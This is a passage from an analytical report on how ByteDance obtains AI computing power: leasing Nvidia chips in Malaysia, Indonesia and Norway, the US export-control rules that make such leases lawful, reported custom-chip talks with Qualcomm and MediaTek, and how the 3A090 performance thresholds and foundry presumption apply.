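The Journal also reported that, as of March 2026, ByteDance was in talks to use more than 7,000 B200s at a data center in Indonesia. At the Malaysian price per chip, that hardware would cost nearly $490 million. The plan is separate from an Indonesian deal that the Financial Times described in December, in which Tencent will lease about 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips from Nscale.

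Norway provides better evidence of Blackwell chips in use. Spring accounted for about $24 million of Nscale's $33 million in revenue in 2025, according to figures from Tom's Hardware that Dina cites. That is about $10,400 for each of the 2,304 chips. If ByteDance had them for the second half of the year, it paid roughly $2.40 per chip per hour. That price is a guess because the starting date is. At that rate, 36,000 chips would bring in about $750 million a year, so Aolani would need more than three years to recover $2.5 billion, even before paying for electricity and interest. A lender would want ByteDance to commit for at least that long.

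Nscale's revenue rose to $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, and its largest customer, which it did not name, accounted for 52% of that, or about $73 million. If this customer was still ByteDance, it spent three times as much in those six months as in all of 2025, and must have been renting many more than 2,304 chips. Some of the chips could be in Iceland, since ByteDance's leases with Nscale cover sites in both countries, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). Nscale's agreements with all its Chinese customers, including Tencent, total about $3 billion and are at different stages, but that figure comes from unnamed sources, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

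Before it turned to these neoclouds, ByteDance had been renting chips on a large scale from Oracle, a much bigger US cloud company. In June 2025, *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) described ByteDance as the most underappreciated part of Oracle's growth. It said the relationship had triggered the rise of Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, as the world's second-largest AI hub, and predicted that the relationship would spread to many other countries. Oracle was therefore renting chips to ByteDance openly well before anyone reported the Aolani plan.

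### Why renting was lawful

The legal basis for these leases is older than the AI boom. In January 2009, responding to a 2008 inquiry, BIS issued an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (BIS, 2009). The provider also did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

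BIS also concluded that a cloud provider would not normally be the exporter when a foreign customer takes the results of its computing to another country, because the customer gets the main benefit. By the same reasoning, Aolani is not the exporter when ByteDance copies a finished model from Malaysia to Beijing. The AI Diffusion Rule, which has not been enforced, would have required a license to export some of the most powerful models.

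BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same principle to programs that customers use on a US server without downloading them. It concerned encryption software, so it is less relevant to AI chips than the 2009 opinion. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, counted it as the third BIS opinion on cloud services and thought it completed the guidance on how providers could legally serve customers abroad.

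Those opinions still described the law when the Journal reported the Malaysian plan. Until November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centers from giving users remote access to hardware that could not be sent to their countries without a license, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

An advisory opinion applies to a particular set of facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The request described a service in which work moved around a shifting pool of machines and the provider could not see what its customers were running. Reserving hundreds of racks for one customer is different, but BIS's main answer depended on the provider not sending the customer anything, which is also true when the racks are reserved.

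The 2009 opinion also had exceptions. A provider that sent controlled software or technical instructions to its customer would be exporting them. US companies and citizens still needed a license to provide a service they knew would directly help with certain missile programs or with chemical or biological weapons. The May 2025 guidance raised similar concerns about AI training. Macquarie addressed that risk in its loan to Nscale, which, according to Faisal, required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and report suspicious configurations.

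The opinions cover only the lease. Sending the racks to Aolani is an ordinary export, and whether it needed a license depended on the buyer and the destination. Aolani is headquartered in Singapore, so it passed the headquarters test as long as its ultimate parent was not headquartered in China. That is why the ownership of the Cayman holding company matters. Malaysia was not a D:5 country, and exporters typically did not need a license to ship AI chips there, as Tom's Hardware explains.

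The chips also had to stay in Malaysia. According to The Decoder, The Information reported in late 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training on thousands of Blackwell chips that smugglers had taken out of Southeast Asian data centers and shipped to China. Such shipments would be illegal no matter how the original buyer had described itself, and Malaysia had introduced a permit requirement in July 2025 to stop them. ByteDance has no reason to move the chips it leases, because it can use them where they are.

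Aolani told the Journal that it fully complied with export controls and that its customers neither owned the chips nor had any claim over them. A right for ByteDance to take the racks at the end of the lease, for example, would matter because BIS could treat the handover as a transfer that needs a license. The lease is not public, so outsiders cannot check Aolani's statement against it.

Nvidia agreed that the arrangement was legal. It said the export rules were designed to allow companies to build and run clouds outside controlled countries, and that its finance and compliance teams cleared every cloud partner before shipping it any products. Nvidia also argued that selling to these clouds would bring tens of billions of dollars to the United States. Nvidia has an interest in making these claims, but Wiley's description of the law supports its account of what the rules allowed.

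Tom's Hardware went further, writing in a subheading that BIS was "on board", but the article cites no statement from BIS. If a lease did not need a license, BIS would not have had to approve it, so the lack of an objection is weak evidence of what officials thought. According to The Decoder, the US government had already made G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, in 2024 to keep its access to Nvidia chips and secure an investment from Microsoft.

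### Training abroad and running models at home

Renting abroad is part of a wider pattern among Chinese AI companies, which train models on Nvidia chips in other countries and run them on Chinese chips at home. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers. Chinese policy encourages companies to prioritize domestic chips for inference, or running trained models.

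The split makes technical sense. The chips in a training job exchange data constantly, so training depends heavily on the quality of the chips and the connections between them. Inference is easier to divide up because one user's request does not depend on another's. If Chinese chips are slower, a company can often compensate by installing more of them, though this uses more electricity and space.

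A trained model is also easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each is a one-terabyte file, which takes less than 15 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The training data can be much larger, particularly for a company that makes video generators. A petabyte, or a thousand terabytes, would take more than nine days to send over the same connection.

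Some companies have sent the data by air instead. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives, to train a model on servers their employer had rented there. Moving data is probably a smaller problem for ByteDance than for a start-up, because ByteDance can afford faster connections than most companies and TikTok's videos come largely from users outside China.

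Chinese law may be a bigger obstacle, because it restricts companies from sending personal data abroad. This makes it hard to train a model in Malaysia on the records of a Chinese bank or hospital, so companies have to do much of that work in China, on whatever chips they have there. The same restrictions are a reason to run Doubao in China. Distance is a weak reason, because a signal could travel from Beijing to southern Malaysia and back in about a twentieth of a second, which few chatbot users would notice.

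Switching chips between training and inference takes engineering work. Developers write much of their code for Nvidia's software, which does not run on Chinese processors. Before a model trained in Malaysia can answer requests on a Chinese chip, engineers have to adapt the code, sometimes convert the parameters to a different number format, and check that the answers are no worse. They have to repeat at least some of this for every new model and every type of chip.

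Training and inference are also becoming harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, a model attempts a task many times and the training system adjusts the model's parameters according to which attempts succeeded. Generating the attempts is inference, but it has to use the latest version of the model, so companies usually do it in the same data center as the rest of the training. ByteDance also has to serve users outside China, which was one purpose of the Malaysian cluster. Chinese chips in China can therefore take over only some of ByteDance's inference.

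Renting leaves ByteDance dependent on its cloud providers' access to Nvidia's chips. If a lease ends partway through a training run, ByteDance can save the unfinished model, but it can continue training only if it finds another cluster with enough suitable chips. It has no claim on the hardware, which was part of what made the lease legal, so it has no right to take the racks with it.

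## What Qualcomm and ByteDance are reported to have agreed

A custom chip would let ByteDance own AI hardware rather than lease it. Qualcomm is best known for smartphone processors and modems, and it recently began designing data center chips for other companies. In May and June 2026, three news organizations reported that Qualcomm was working with ByteDance, or hoped to. All three relied on unnamed sources, whose accounts differ on which chip was involved and whether the companies had a deal.

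### Three reports in five weeks

Bloomberg first reported on 26 May that Qualcomm had reached a deal to supply millions of custom chips to support ByteDance's AI agent software. It cited people familiar with the matter, according to Singh in *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with TikTok owner ByteDance, Bloomberg News reports*. Qualcomm would also help ByteDance get a chip it had already designed ready for production. Quartz notes that this detail came from a separate source, so that chip and the millions of custom chips may not be part of the same project.

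Qualcomm declined to comment and ByteDance did not reply to Bloomberg. Reuters could not verify the story. Qualcomm's shares still rose by as much as 8.3% that day.

Four weeks later, Reuters' own reporting was less definite. *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip-design services to ByteDance, sources say* cites four people who said Qualcomm was in talks to provide chip-design services to ByteDance. Three of them said the outcome was uncertain. The talks might not lead to a finished design or to manufacturing, and ByteDance could choose other partners. One person said the companies were discussing video processing units and aimed to start mass production by the end of 2026.

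*Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (Constantin, 2026) retold the Reuters story the same day and added that the two sides had "signed nothing". That is a reasonable inference, but it goes slightly beyond Reuters, whose sources said the outcome was uncertain and did not mention signatures.

On 29 June, the South China Morning Post published the third report, which concerned a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's programs. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance was working with Qualcomm to develop its next CPU faster and to help secure factory capacity for it. Three people familiar with the matter said ByteDance planned to finish the design by early 2027 at the latest and begin mass production in the second half of that year.

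| Report | Kind of chip | Qualcomm's part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 26 May | Custom chips for AI agent software | Supply millions of chips; bring a finished design into production | Agreed |
| Reuters, 24 June | Custom chips, possibly video processors | Design services, partly using technology from Alphawave, a company it had bought | In talks, outcome uncertain |
| Chen, 29 June | CPU | Faster development and help with factory capacity | Under way |

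These accounts could all be true if they describe different chips or different stages of the same relationship. The companies could have agreed on the outline of a deal and started engineering work, but still have been negotiating price and volume months later. Bloomberg's sources may also have been too optimistic. The Reuters report is later and attributes its doubts to three people, so it is the better guide to the situation in late June. The companies were probably working together in some form by then, but there is no firm evidence that ByteDance had committed to buying anything.

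### How a design-service company turns a design into a chip

Part of the disagreement may come from how the chip-design business works. A company that wants its own chip can hire a design-service company for some or all of the work, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The customer decides what the chip must do, how fast, and within what limits on power and cost. For a video company this might be the number of video streams the chip has to compress at once.
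2. Engineers describe the chip's logic in code, setting out what each circuit does at every tick of the clock. They then simulate it for months to find errors, because a mistake that would take minutes to fix in software can be permanent in silicon.
3. They add ready-made circuit blocks for standard jobs, such as reading memory or communicating with other chips. Hardly any company designs all of these itself.
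4. In physical design, software and engineers turn the code into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them. Signals have to arrive on time, and no part of the chip may overheat.
5. The team sends the finished layout to a factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuits, and uses them to produce sample chips. If the samples have a serious fault, the team must correct the layout and pay for at least some new masks.
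6. Once the samples work, the factory produces wafers, the silicon discs that each hold many chips. Other lines cut them up, put the chips into packages, often together with memory, and test them. The chip's owner needs to have reserved capacity for all of this well in advance.

Tony Pialis, who runs Qualcomm's data center business, told investors in June that the company helps customers build chips to their specifications and can join at several stages (Qualcomm, 2026). It can help write the logic, or convert an existing design into chiplets, which are smaller chips that work together in one package. He said Qualcomm then uses its manufacturing experience to improve the yield, the share of chips that work.

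The "completed" design in the Bloomberg report was therefore probably complete only up to the second step. If ByteDance already had a full physical layout, it would mainly have needed a factory.

Customers usually pay a design-service company a fee for the engineering. In many of these contracts, the company also orders the wafers, arranges the packaging and sells the customer finished chips at a markup. Bloomberg's "supply" and Reuters' "design services" can therefore describe the same contract. The markup is normally worth far more than the fee, so Qualcomm has a strong interest in supplying the chips as well as designing them.

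### What Qualcomm could bring

Two of Reuters' sources said the ByteDance chips would be partly based on technology from Alphawave Semi, a specialist in high-speed connections that Qualcomm bought in 2025 for about $2.4 billion. Pialis founded Alphawave and was its chief executive. According to Converge Digest's *Qualcomm completes Alphawave Semi deal, expands data center ambitions*, the purchase brought Qualcomm closer to what the biggest data center operators need.

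Alphawave's main product is a circuit block called a SerDes, short for serializer/deserializer. Inside a chip, data travels along thousands of slow parallel wires, but the chip has room for far fewer connections to the outside. A SerDes combines the data into a very fast stream on a few wires, and another SerDes at the far end splits it up again. Alphawave's fastest run at 224 gigabits (28 gigabytes) per second on each channel.

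At that speed, signals weaken and distort within centimeters of copper, and the receiving circuit has to reconstruct them. These blocks depend on the electrical behavior of particular transistors, so engineers must largely redesign them for each new factory process. A company such as ByteDance can hire people to write the logic of a video processor, but it would need years to develop a competitive SerDes, so companies normally buy one.

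Qualcomm's other advantage is that it is a very large customer of chip factories. Its chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told investors that it uses more than a million wafers a year on the most advanced processes and finalizes more than 75 chip designs for manufacture. He said Qualcomm sometimes starts mass production before it has received the first samples. This saves months, but a design fault can ruin a lot of expensive silicon.

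This could interest ByteDance because it would be a small and unfamiliar customer at TSMC, while Qualcomm could fit an order for a million ByteDance chips into its normal business. As a rough calculation, if the chip measures 400 square millimeters, about half the size of the largest chip a factory can print in one piece, and each wafer yields 100 good chips, the order would take 10,000 wafers. That is less than 1% of what Qualcomm uses on advanced processes in a year.

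That advantage is limited because phone chips do not use the advanced packaging that the most powerful AI chips need, so Qualcomm's wafer purchases do not guarantee it access to that packaging. Wheatley (2026) reported in *The chips are down* that Amon told analysts in November that supply was holding back Qualcomm's data center sales: "We don't have a demand issue; it's a supply issue." If Qualcomm cannot get enough capacity, ByteDance has to compete with Qualcomm's other customers for what there is.

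### An AI accelerator, a video processor or a CPU

Bloomberg called the chips ASICs, but that term is broad enough to cover all three kinds in the reports.

An inference accelerator consists mostly of arithmetic circuits and memory connections, and it is the only one of the three that could directly replace an Nvidia GPU. Reuters had reported before June that ByteDance was developing an AI chip for inference and its own CPUs. An inference accelerator would be the most natural reading of "AI agent software", since agents need so much inference.

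A video processing unit compresses video and converts it between formats. When someone uploads a clip to TikTok, the service makes several copies at different sizes and qualities so that the clip plays on both an old phone with a weak signal and a new one on fast Wi-Fi. Ordinary processors can do this, but circuits built for the purpose use far less electricity, which is why Google designed such a chip for YouTube. ByteDance handles so many videos that it could save a lot of money with one, although a video processor cannot run Doubao.

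A CPU cannot replace a GPU either, but agents have made CPUs more important. An agent that books a trip has to open web pages, run small programs, search files and pass the results back to the model. The model runs on an accelerator, and most of the rest runs on CPUs. Chen says companies are reassessing CPUs because of this shift toward "complex task orchestration", and Pialis told investors that data center customers had already bought up the available supply. So the millions of chips to "support" agent software could be CPUs.

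None of the candidates fits every detail. The CPU's dates are too late for a design that was complete in May, although one person told Chen that ByteDance had used an early version internally since late 2025. The video processor fits the dates better. A factory typically needs three months or more to make samples of an advanced chip, and testing takes longer still, so mass production by December was realistic only if ByteDance had nearly finished the design by June. But a video processor has little to do with agents. The inference chip fits Bloomberg's description of the purpose, but none of the three reports directly links Qualcomm to it.

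The number of chips also suggests a low price per chip. Qualcomm expects about $5 billion of data center revenue in its 2027 fiscal year, which began in late September 2026, according to Quartr's *Qualcomm (QCOM) Investor Day 2026 summary*. If ByteDance bought a million chips that year and accounted for all of that revenue, each chip would cost $5,000. Qualcomm has other customers, so the real price would have to be well below that. By comparison, the weakened RTX Pro 5500 cards that ByteDance and others ordered from Nvidia list at nearly $12,000 each.

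The calculation is rough, because ByteDance might spread its purchase of "millions" of chips over many years. Still, either the deliveries are slow or the chips are much cheaper than a leading AI accelerator. Such prices would fit CPUs, video processors or small inference chips, but not a rival to Nvidia's B200.

Some later coverage blurred these differences. *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, has a second headline about an "AI accelerator to rival Nvidia", although it followed news about the CPU. ByteDance can already buy ordinary CPUs from American companies. If Qualcomm helps only with a CPU or a video processor, the deal saves ByteDance money and eases a shortage but does little to get around the controls on AI chips.

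### Qualcomm's own AI chips are a separate business

Qualcomm also sells AI accelerators under its own name, separate from the ByteDance project. In late 2025 it announced the AI200 and AI250, inference chips that it also sells as cards and complete racks, with the first deployments due in 2026 (South, 2025). Qualcomm decides what these chips do, owns the designs and can sell them to anyone the law allows. In a custom project, the customer decides what the chip does and is the only one who uses it.

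The AI250 arranges memory in a new way. In most AI accelerators, memory chips sit beside the processor and exchange data with it over thousands of tiny wires. Qualcomm puts a processor directly under the memory stack, so data travels a shorter distance. The company claims this gives six times as much memory bandwidth per watt as competing products. Outsiders cannot test that yet because commercial samples are not due until mid-2027, according to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm outlines new CPU, AI accelerator roadmap, inks deal with Meta*. A successor, the AI300, should follow in 2028.

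The first customer Qualcomm announced for its accelerators was HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company. Amon told an investor conference around the time of the Bloomberg report that the HUMAIN contract was for accelerators, not CPUs, according to MarketBeat's *Qualcomm CEO Sees Handset Bottom, "Multiple Billions" in Data Center Revenue Ahead*. He described custom chips as a different opportunity.

Qualcomm is also developing its own CPU, the C1000, with more than 250 cores. In *Qualcomm Unveils Data Center Roadmap At Investor Day 2026* (2026), Counterpoint Research expects it to ship in the second half of 2028, about a year after ByteDance wants to mass-produce its CPU, so ByteDance's chip cannot simply be a relabelled C1000. The two might share some parts, because Amon said customers could use Qualcomm's CPU technology as a chiplet in their own designs.

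None of the three reports describes ByteDance as a buyer of the AI200, the AI250 or the C1000.

### What Qualcomm has confirmed

Qualcomm has confirmed that it has large customers for custom chips, without naming ByteDance. On 29 April, a month before the Bloomberg story, Qualcomm (2026) announced that a custom chip project for a "leading hyperscaler" was on track for first shipments later in the year. A hyperscaler operates very large data centers. The word usually refers to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, but ByteDance is big enough to count.

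At the investor conference, Amon repeated that shipments would begin in 2026 and said that custom chips should make a "material" contribution to data center revenue in 2027. He explained that "material" would have to mean billions of dollars for a company of Qualcomm's size.

The investor day took place on 24 June, the day Reuters published its story. Pialis acknowledged "rampant speculation" about the custom chips and said Qualcomm had won two major hyperscaler deals in the previous six months. He said the deals would bring in meaningful revenue from the end of 2026. He introduced recorded messages from the heads of Microsoft, Meta and HUMAIN but did not name the customers for the custom chips.

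It is unclear whether ByteDance is one of the two. The dates match, and an American company might well prefer not to announce a big Chinese customer on stage in New York. But if Pialis had already won the ByteDance contract, Reuters' sources should not have been so unsure of the outcome that same day, unless they were talking about an additional chip. Both deals could also be with other customers. In September, Qualcomm announced a collaboration with Amazon on several generations of data center products. Pialis also mentioned older custom projects from Alphawave that were moving into production, so some of the first shipments may come from those projects rather than the 2026 deals.

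The latest results do not settle the matter. On 4 November Qualcomm reported $650 million of data center revenue for the quarter that ended in September, according to Wheatley. Pialis had said that revenue from custom chips would start in the following quarter, so most of the $650 million presumably came from other products. Amon announced another deal with an unnamed hyperscaler, for chips that connect computers by optical fiber. He also repeated the $5 billion goal for fiscal 2027, which requires data center revenue to average $1.25 billion a quarter, nearly twice the latest figure.

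As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that Qualcomm has shipped a custom chip to ByteDance. If mass production of a video processor is on schedule, it is starting about now. Qualcomm will probably report its October–December results around the end of January, but it can report billions in custom chip revenue without naming its customers.

ByteDance has said even less. According to Chen, it has rapidly expanded its chip design work in recent years but has never publicly disclosed its progress.

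### Why Qualcomm wants the business

Phones brought in about 72% of Qualcomm's revenue at the end of 2025, according to GSMA Intelligence's *Qualcomm Investor Day 2026*. The phone market then shrank. Data centers were buying so much memory that its price rose sharply, and phone makers passed the cost on to customers, who bought fewer phones. Reuters reported in June that global shipments were heading for their steepest annual fall on record.

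In the quarter that ended in September, Qualcomm's phone chip sales fell 26% to $5.14 billion. The drop of about $1.8 billion was nearly three times Qualcomm's data center revenue. Its total revenue for the fiscal year fell 3% to $43.1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time*.

Qualcomm (2026) wants phones to provide only about a third of its chip revenue by fiscal 2029. It also set targets of more than $15 billion a year from data centers and $40 billion from everything other than phones. If $40 billion is two-thirds of the total, chip revenue would be about $60 billion, and data centers would provide at least a quarter of it. Two years before it announced these targets, the company had almost no data center business.

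A customer the size of ByteDance would also help Qualcomm build a track record in custom chips. Buyers look for past success when choosing a designer, since a failed chip can set them back a year. Broadcom and Marvell have such a record, while Qualcomm is only starting to build one.

The same announcement lists as a risk that a "significant portion" of Qualcomm's business is concentrated in China, a risk made worse by tension between the US and Chinese governments. Many of the biggest Chinese phone makers use its chips. Selling to ByteDance would make Qualcomm less dependent on phones but more dependent on China, and would add a business that the US government watches more closely than phone chips. Qualcomm seems to think the tradeoff is worthwhile, which makes sense if it believes it is already so exposed to China that one more customer changes little.

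### Why ByteDance wants its own chips

ByteDance's main reason is the cost of serving its AI products. The company's demand for computing has surged as Doubao and the video generator Seedance have grown, and agents will add to it. Pialis told investors that a single request to an agent can trigger 50 to 100 times as many model calls as a request to an earlier chatbot. He was selling chips for this purpose, so the figure may be high, but it is not disputed that agents make more calls.

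A custom chip is cheap only in large numbers. If design, masks and testing cost $400 million, a plausible amount for an advanced chip, they add $8,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 50,000 but only $200 in a run of two million. A start-up could not justify the expense, but ByteDance might easily use two million of a suitable chip. It also knows exactly which models and video formats its chips have to handle, and it would keep the profit margin that Nvidia would otherwise earn.

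ByteDance also wants to rely less on Nvidia after gaining and then losing access to the H800, the H20 and possibly the H200. Owning a chip design gives ByteDance some control, because it can take the logic design to another partner if the first drops out.

The deal would still leave ByteDance dependent on the United States. Qualcomm is an American company, though it would have less power over ByteDance than the American supplier it would replace. The leading chip design software also comes largely from American companies, and TSMC's factories depend on American equipment. Bloomberg reported that the deal would comply with US restrictions only as long as the chips stay within the permitted computing limits.

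### Broadcom, MediaTek and Qualcomm's share

ByteDance worked with Broadcom before Qualcomm. In June 2024, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that ByteDance and Broadcom had discussed a custom 5-nanometer AI processor. Broadcom was already supplying an older 7-nanometer AI processor for ByteDance's data centers, according to Fortune's *TikTok owner ByteDance talks with US tech firm Broadcom* (2024). The companies had not reached a deal on the newer chip, which Reuters' sources said would comply with US restrictions.

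Like the talks with Qualcomm two years later, ByteDance's 2024 talks with Broadcom involved an American design company, a custom AI chip and a promise to comply with export rules. ByteDance has since looked for new partners, which suggests that Broadcom did not meet all its needs. The 5-nanometer project may have failed, or ByteDance may have wanted more kinds of chips than one partner could design.

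In October 2026, ByteDance was in advanced talks to buy custom data center chips from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that competes with Qualcomm in phone chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek's custom AI chips for data centers* (2026). The deal could make ByteDance MediaTek's second-largest customer for custom chips, after Google. The companies had not finalized the agreement, and the volume was not public.

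The news could mean Qualcomm has lost some of the business. Reuters' sources had warned in June that ByteDance might choose other partners, and a company that had really committed to millions of Qualcomm chips would be less likely to need another supplier four months later. The headline described MediaTek's products as AI chips. If they are ByteDance's inference accelerators, Qualcomm may be left with only the CPU and perhaps the video processor.

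But large buyers often use several design companies. Google works with both Broadcom and MediaTek on its tensor processing units, partly to get better prices and partly so that a delay at one does not stop the whole program. ByteDance is developing at least three kinds of chip and has even more reason to spread its orders, since a change in US policy could suddenly stop an American partner from working with it. A Taiwanese partner reduces that risk somewhat, although US rules also apply to chips made in Taiwan.

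Amon kept the $5 billion target three weeks after the MediaTek report. Either Qualcomm did not expect to lose much to MediaTek, or ByteDance was never a large part of its forecast. Since Qualcomm was short of supply, it could have sold any freed capacity to someone else. The MediaTek talks give ByteDance a plausible second source of custom chips if the Qualcomm deal shrinks or never gets past the talks that Reuters described.

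## Whether a custom chip falls under the US rules

US export controls can apply to chips made to order. The EAR's entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, covers application-specific integrated circuits as well as GPUs, neural processors and vision processors. Whether Qualcomm could sell ByteDance a custom chip without a license depends on how fast the chip is and how much silicon it uses. Who designed the chip also matters before it leaves the factory.

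The boldest press claim about the deal is The Next Web's headline, *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design*. According to the article, Qualcomm's chips fall within the US performance limits, and ByteDance is keeping its in-house design within them too. The article gives no speed, size or model number for either. It was based on a Bloomberg report, which said the deal would be legal as long as the chips stayed within the limits, but The Next Web presented that condition as already met.

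### The 3A090 thresholds

The full entry appears in a February 2025 correction from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The November 2026 rule changed where exporters need licenses for these chips, but BIS mentions no change to the performance limits in its summary.

The entry relies on two measures, TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. It sorts processors into two tiers:

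- **3A090.a**, the upper tier, covers a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b**, the lower tier, covers a chip with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A data center chip therefore falls outside both tiers if its TPP is below 1,600, whatever its density. It also falls outside them if its TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400 and its density is below 3.2, or if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density is below 1.6.

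BIS added the density test in October 2023 because a limit on speed alone would have let buyers combine many small, fast chips to match a restricted one. A chip may contain several pieces of silicon, called dies. The area in the formula includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that most factories adopted at around 16 nanometers. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding silicon from an older process. But the whole area of a modern logic die counts, including any memory on it, so adding memory to the die lowers the density and may also make the chip better at inference.

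Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from both tiers if they are not "designed or marketed" for data centers. This exemption covers many graphics cards and consumer devices, but it would not help ByteDance, which wants its chips for data centers.

Sellers can ship some controlled chips under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. It covers data center chips in the lower tier and non-data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. To ship to China, the seller must notify BIS in advance, and BIS can still require a license application. BIS would therefore review a lower-tier chip for ByteDance, but might not require a full licensing process.

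### An invented chip, and what it costs to stay below the limits

The following chip is invented and does not reflect any leaked specification. Suppose ByteDance's engineers want an inference chip that performs 500 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 400 square millimeters of silicon. Its TPP is 500 × 8 = 4,000, below the main limit of 4,800. Its density is 4,000 ÷ 400 = 10, which is well above 5.92, so the chip falls into the upper tier. The engineers could change it in several ways:

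| Version of the invented chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Logic area (mm²) | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 400 | 4,000 | 10.0 | 3A090.a |
| Slower | 280 | 400 | 2,240 | 5.6 | 3A090.b |
| Slower and larger | 299 | 750 | 2,392 | 3.19 | Outside both tiers |
| Same speed, much larger | 500 | 2,600 | 4,000 | 1.54 | Outside both tiers |
| Small | 199 | 160 | 1,592 | 9.95 | Outside both tiers |

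The much larger version runs at full speed but needs 6.5 times as much silicon, about three times the area that a factory can print in one piece, and few customers would pay for that. The slower and larger version loses 40% of the speed and needs nearly twice the area. Nvidia's H20 is similar to this second version, with a TPP just under 2,400 on a very large die.

The small version looks like the best buy. It does as much arithmetic per square millimeter as the original, and small dies are cheaper to make because a defect ruins less silicon. The buyer would need two and a half small chips to match the original, or ten to match the arithmetic speed of an H200. Two million would have about the same combined TPP as 200,000 H200s, which is twice the number that the United States reportedly allowed ByteDance to buy. 3A090 measures each chip separately, so it would not cover the small chips however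 many ByteDance put in one building.

That comparison makes the small chips look better than they are, because a model spread over ten chips has to keep passing data between them. Each chip also needs its own memory, circuit board space and network connection. These drawbacks matter more in training than in inference.

The thresholds don't limit the speed of connections between chips, which BIS stopped counting in 2023, or the memory bandwidth of processors. Those are the two things that would help most. 3A090 controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside most AI processors, only when a company ships the memory separately. A chip designer with very good connection technology, such as the technology Qualcomm acquired with Alphawave, could make a group of permitted chips considerably more useful than their TPP suggests.

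### Whether the deal works around the controls

No published specification shows where the ByteDance chip falls under the US rules. Bloomberg, Reuters and the South China Morning Post did not report its TPP, die area or memory type, and they disagree even on what kind of chip it is.

The type of chip gives some indication of whether the rules cover it. A video processor would probably have a low TPP. A CPU usually would too, but some newer ones have circuits for AI arithmetic in every core. A hypothetical CPU with 128 cores, each performing 1,024 8-bit operations per clock cycle at two billion cycles a second, would have a TPP of about 2,100. If it had less than about 650 square millimeters of logic, its performance density would be high enough for the controls to apply. An inference accelerator is the most likely of the three to exceed the limits, unless its designers deliberately keep its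 performance down.

James (2026) reported in June, in *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips*, that Qualcomm's new Dragonfly line would include AI accelerators weakened to comply with the export thresholds. Those are Qualcomm's own products, not ByteDance's custom chips, but they make it more plausible that Qualcomm would design a custom chip to the same limits.

Even if it did, "works around" would be a misleading description of the law, because the rule permits companies to sell chips below the thresholds. The phrase makes more sense as a comment on policy, because the rule is meant to limit how much AI computing power Chinese companies can get, and two million small chips would provide a lot of it. Nvidia's A800 and H800 were legal workarounds in that sense until BIS changed the rule. The Next Web's claim is therefore plausible as a description of what the companies intend, but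 it is unproven for the chips themselves and would be wrong if read as meaning evasion.

### The foundry presumption, step by step

A chip factory, or foundry, receives a layout of billions of transistors and a datasheet from its customer, but it cannot easily tell from these how fast the finished chip will be. BIS had earlier told foundries that a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM was a warning sign.

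By January 2025 BIS had concluded that this was not enough. Chips with fewer transistors could exceed the thresholds, and some contracts barred factories from analyzing a customer's design files. A customer could order modest dies from one company and have another combine them into a powerful package. BIS wrote that the risk was "not hypothetical". A few months earlier, analysts had found TSMC silicon inside an AI processor from Huawei, a company TSMC could not lawfully supply.

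BIS responded with the foundry presumption, which reverses the burden of proof. It works as follows:

1. The factory looks at its own manufacturing process. The presumption covers any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors. That includes nearly every modern processor, whether for a phone, a video server or an AI cluster.
2. When the factory or an outside packaging company wants to ship the chip, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centers. The presumption applies only to factories and packagers. Once Qualcomm has the finished chips, it can classify them by their actual performance.
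3. The factory checks who designed the chip. If the designer is "approved" or "authorized", a datasheet or signed statement showing that the TPP and density are below the 3A090.a limits overcomes the presumption.
4. If the designer is neither, someone trustworthy has to count the transistors in the finished package. This can be the factory, if it does the packaging itself outside China and the other D:5 countries, or a packaging company on BIS's approved list. The count must be below 30 billion. For chips without HBM, the January 2025 rule raised the limit to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
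5. If none of this works, the factory has to follow the license requirements for 3A090.a, however slow the chip really is.

A statement from the customer does not help overcome the presumption unless the customer is an approved or authorized designer. The law firm ArentFox Schiff gives a similar account of the ways to overcome it.

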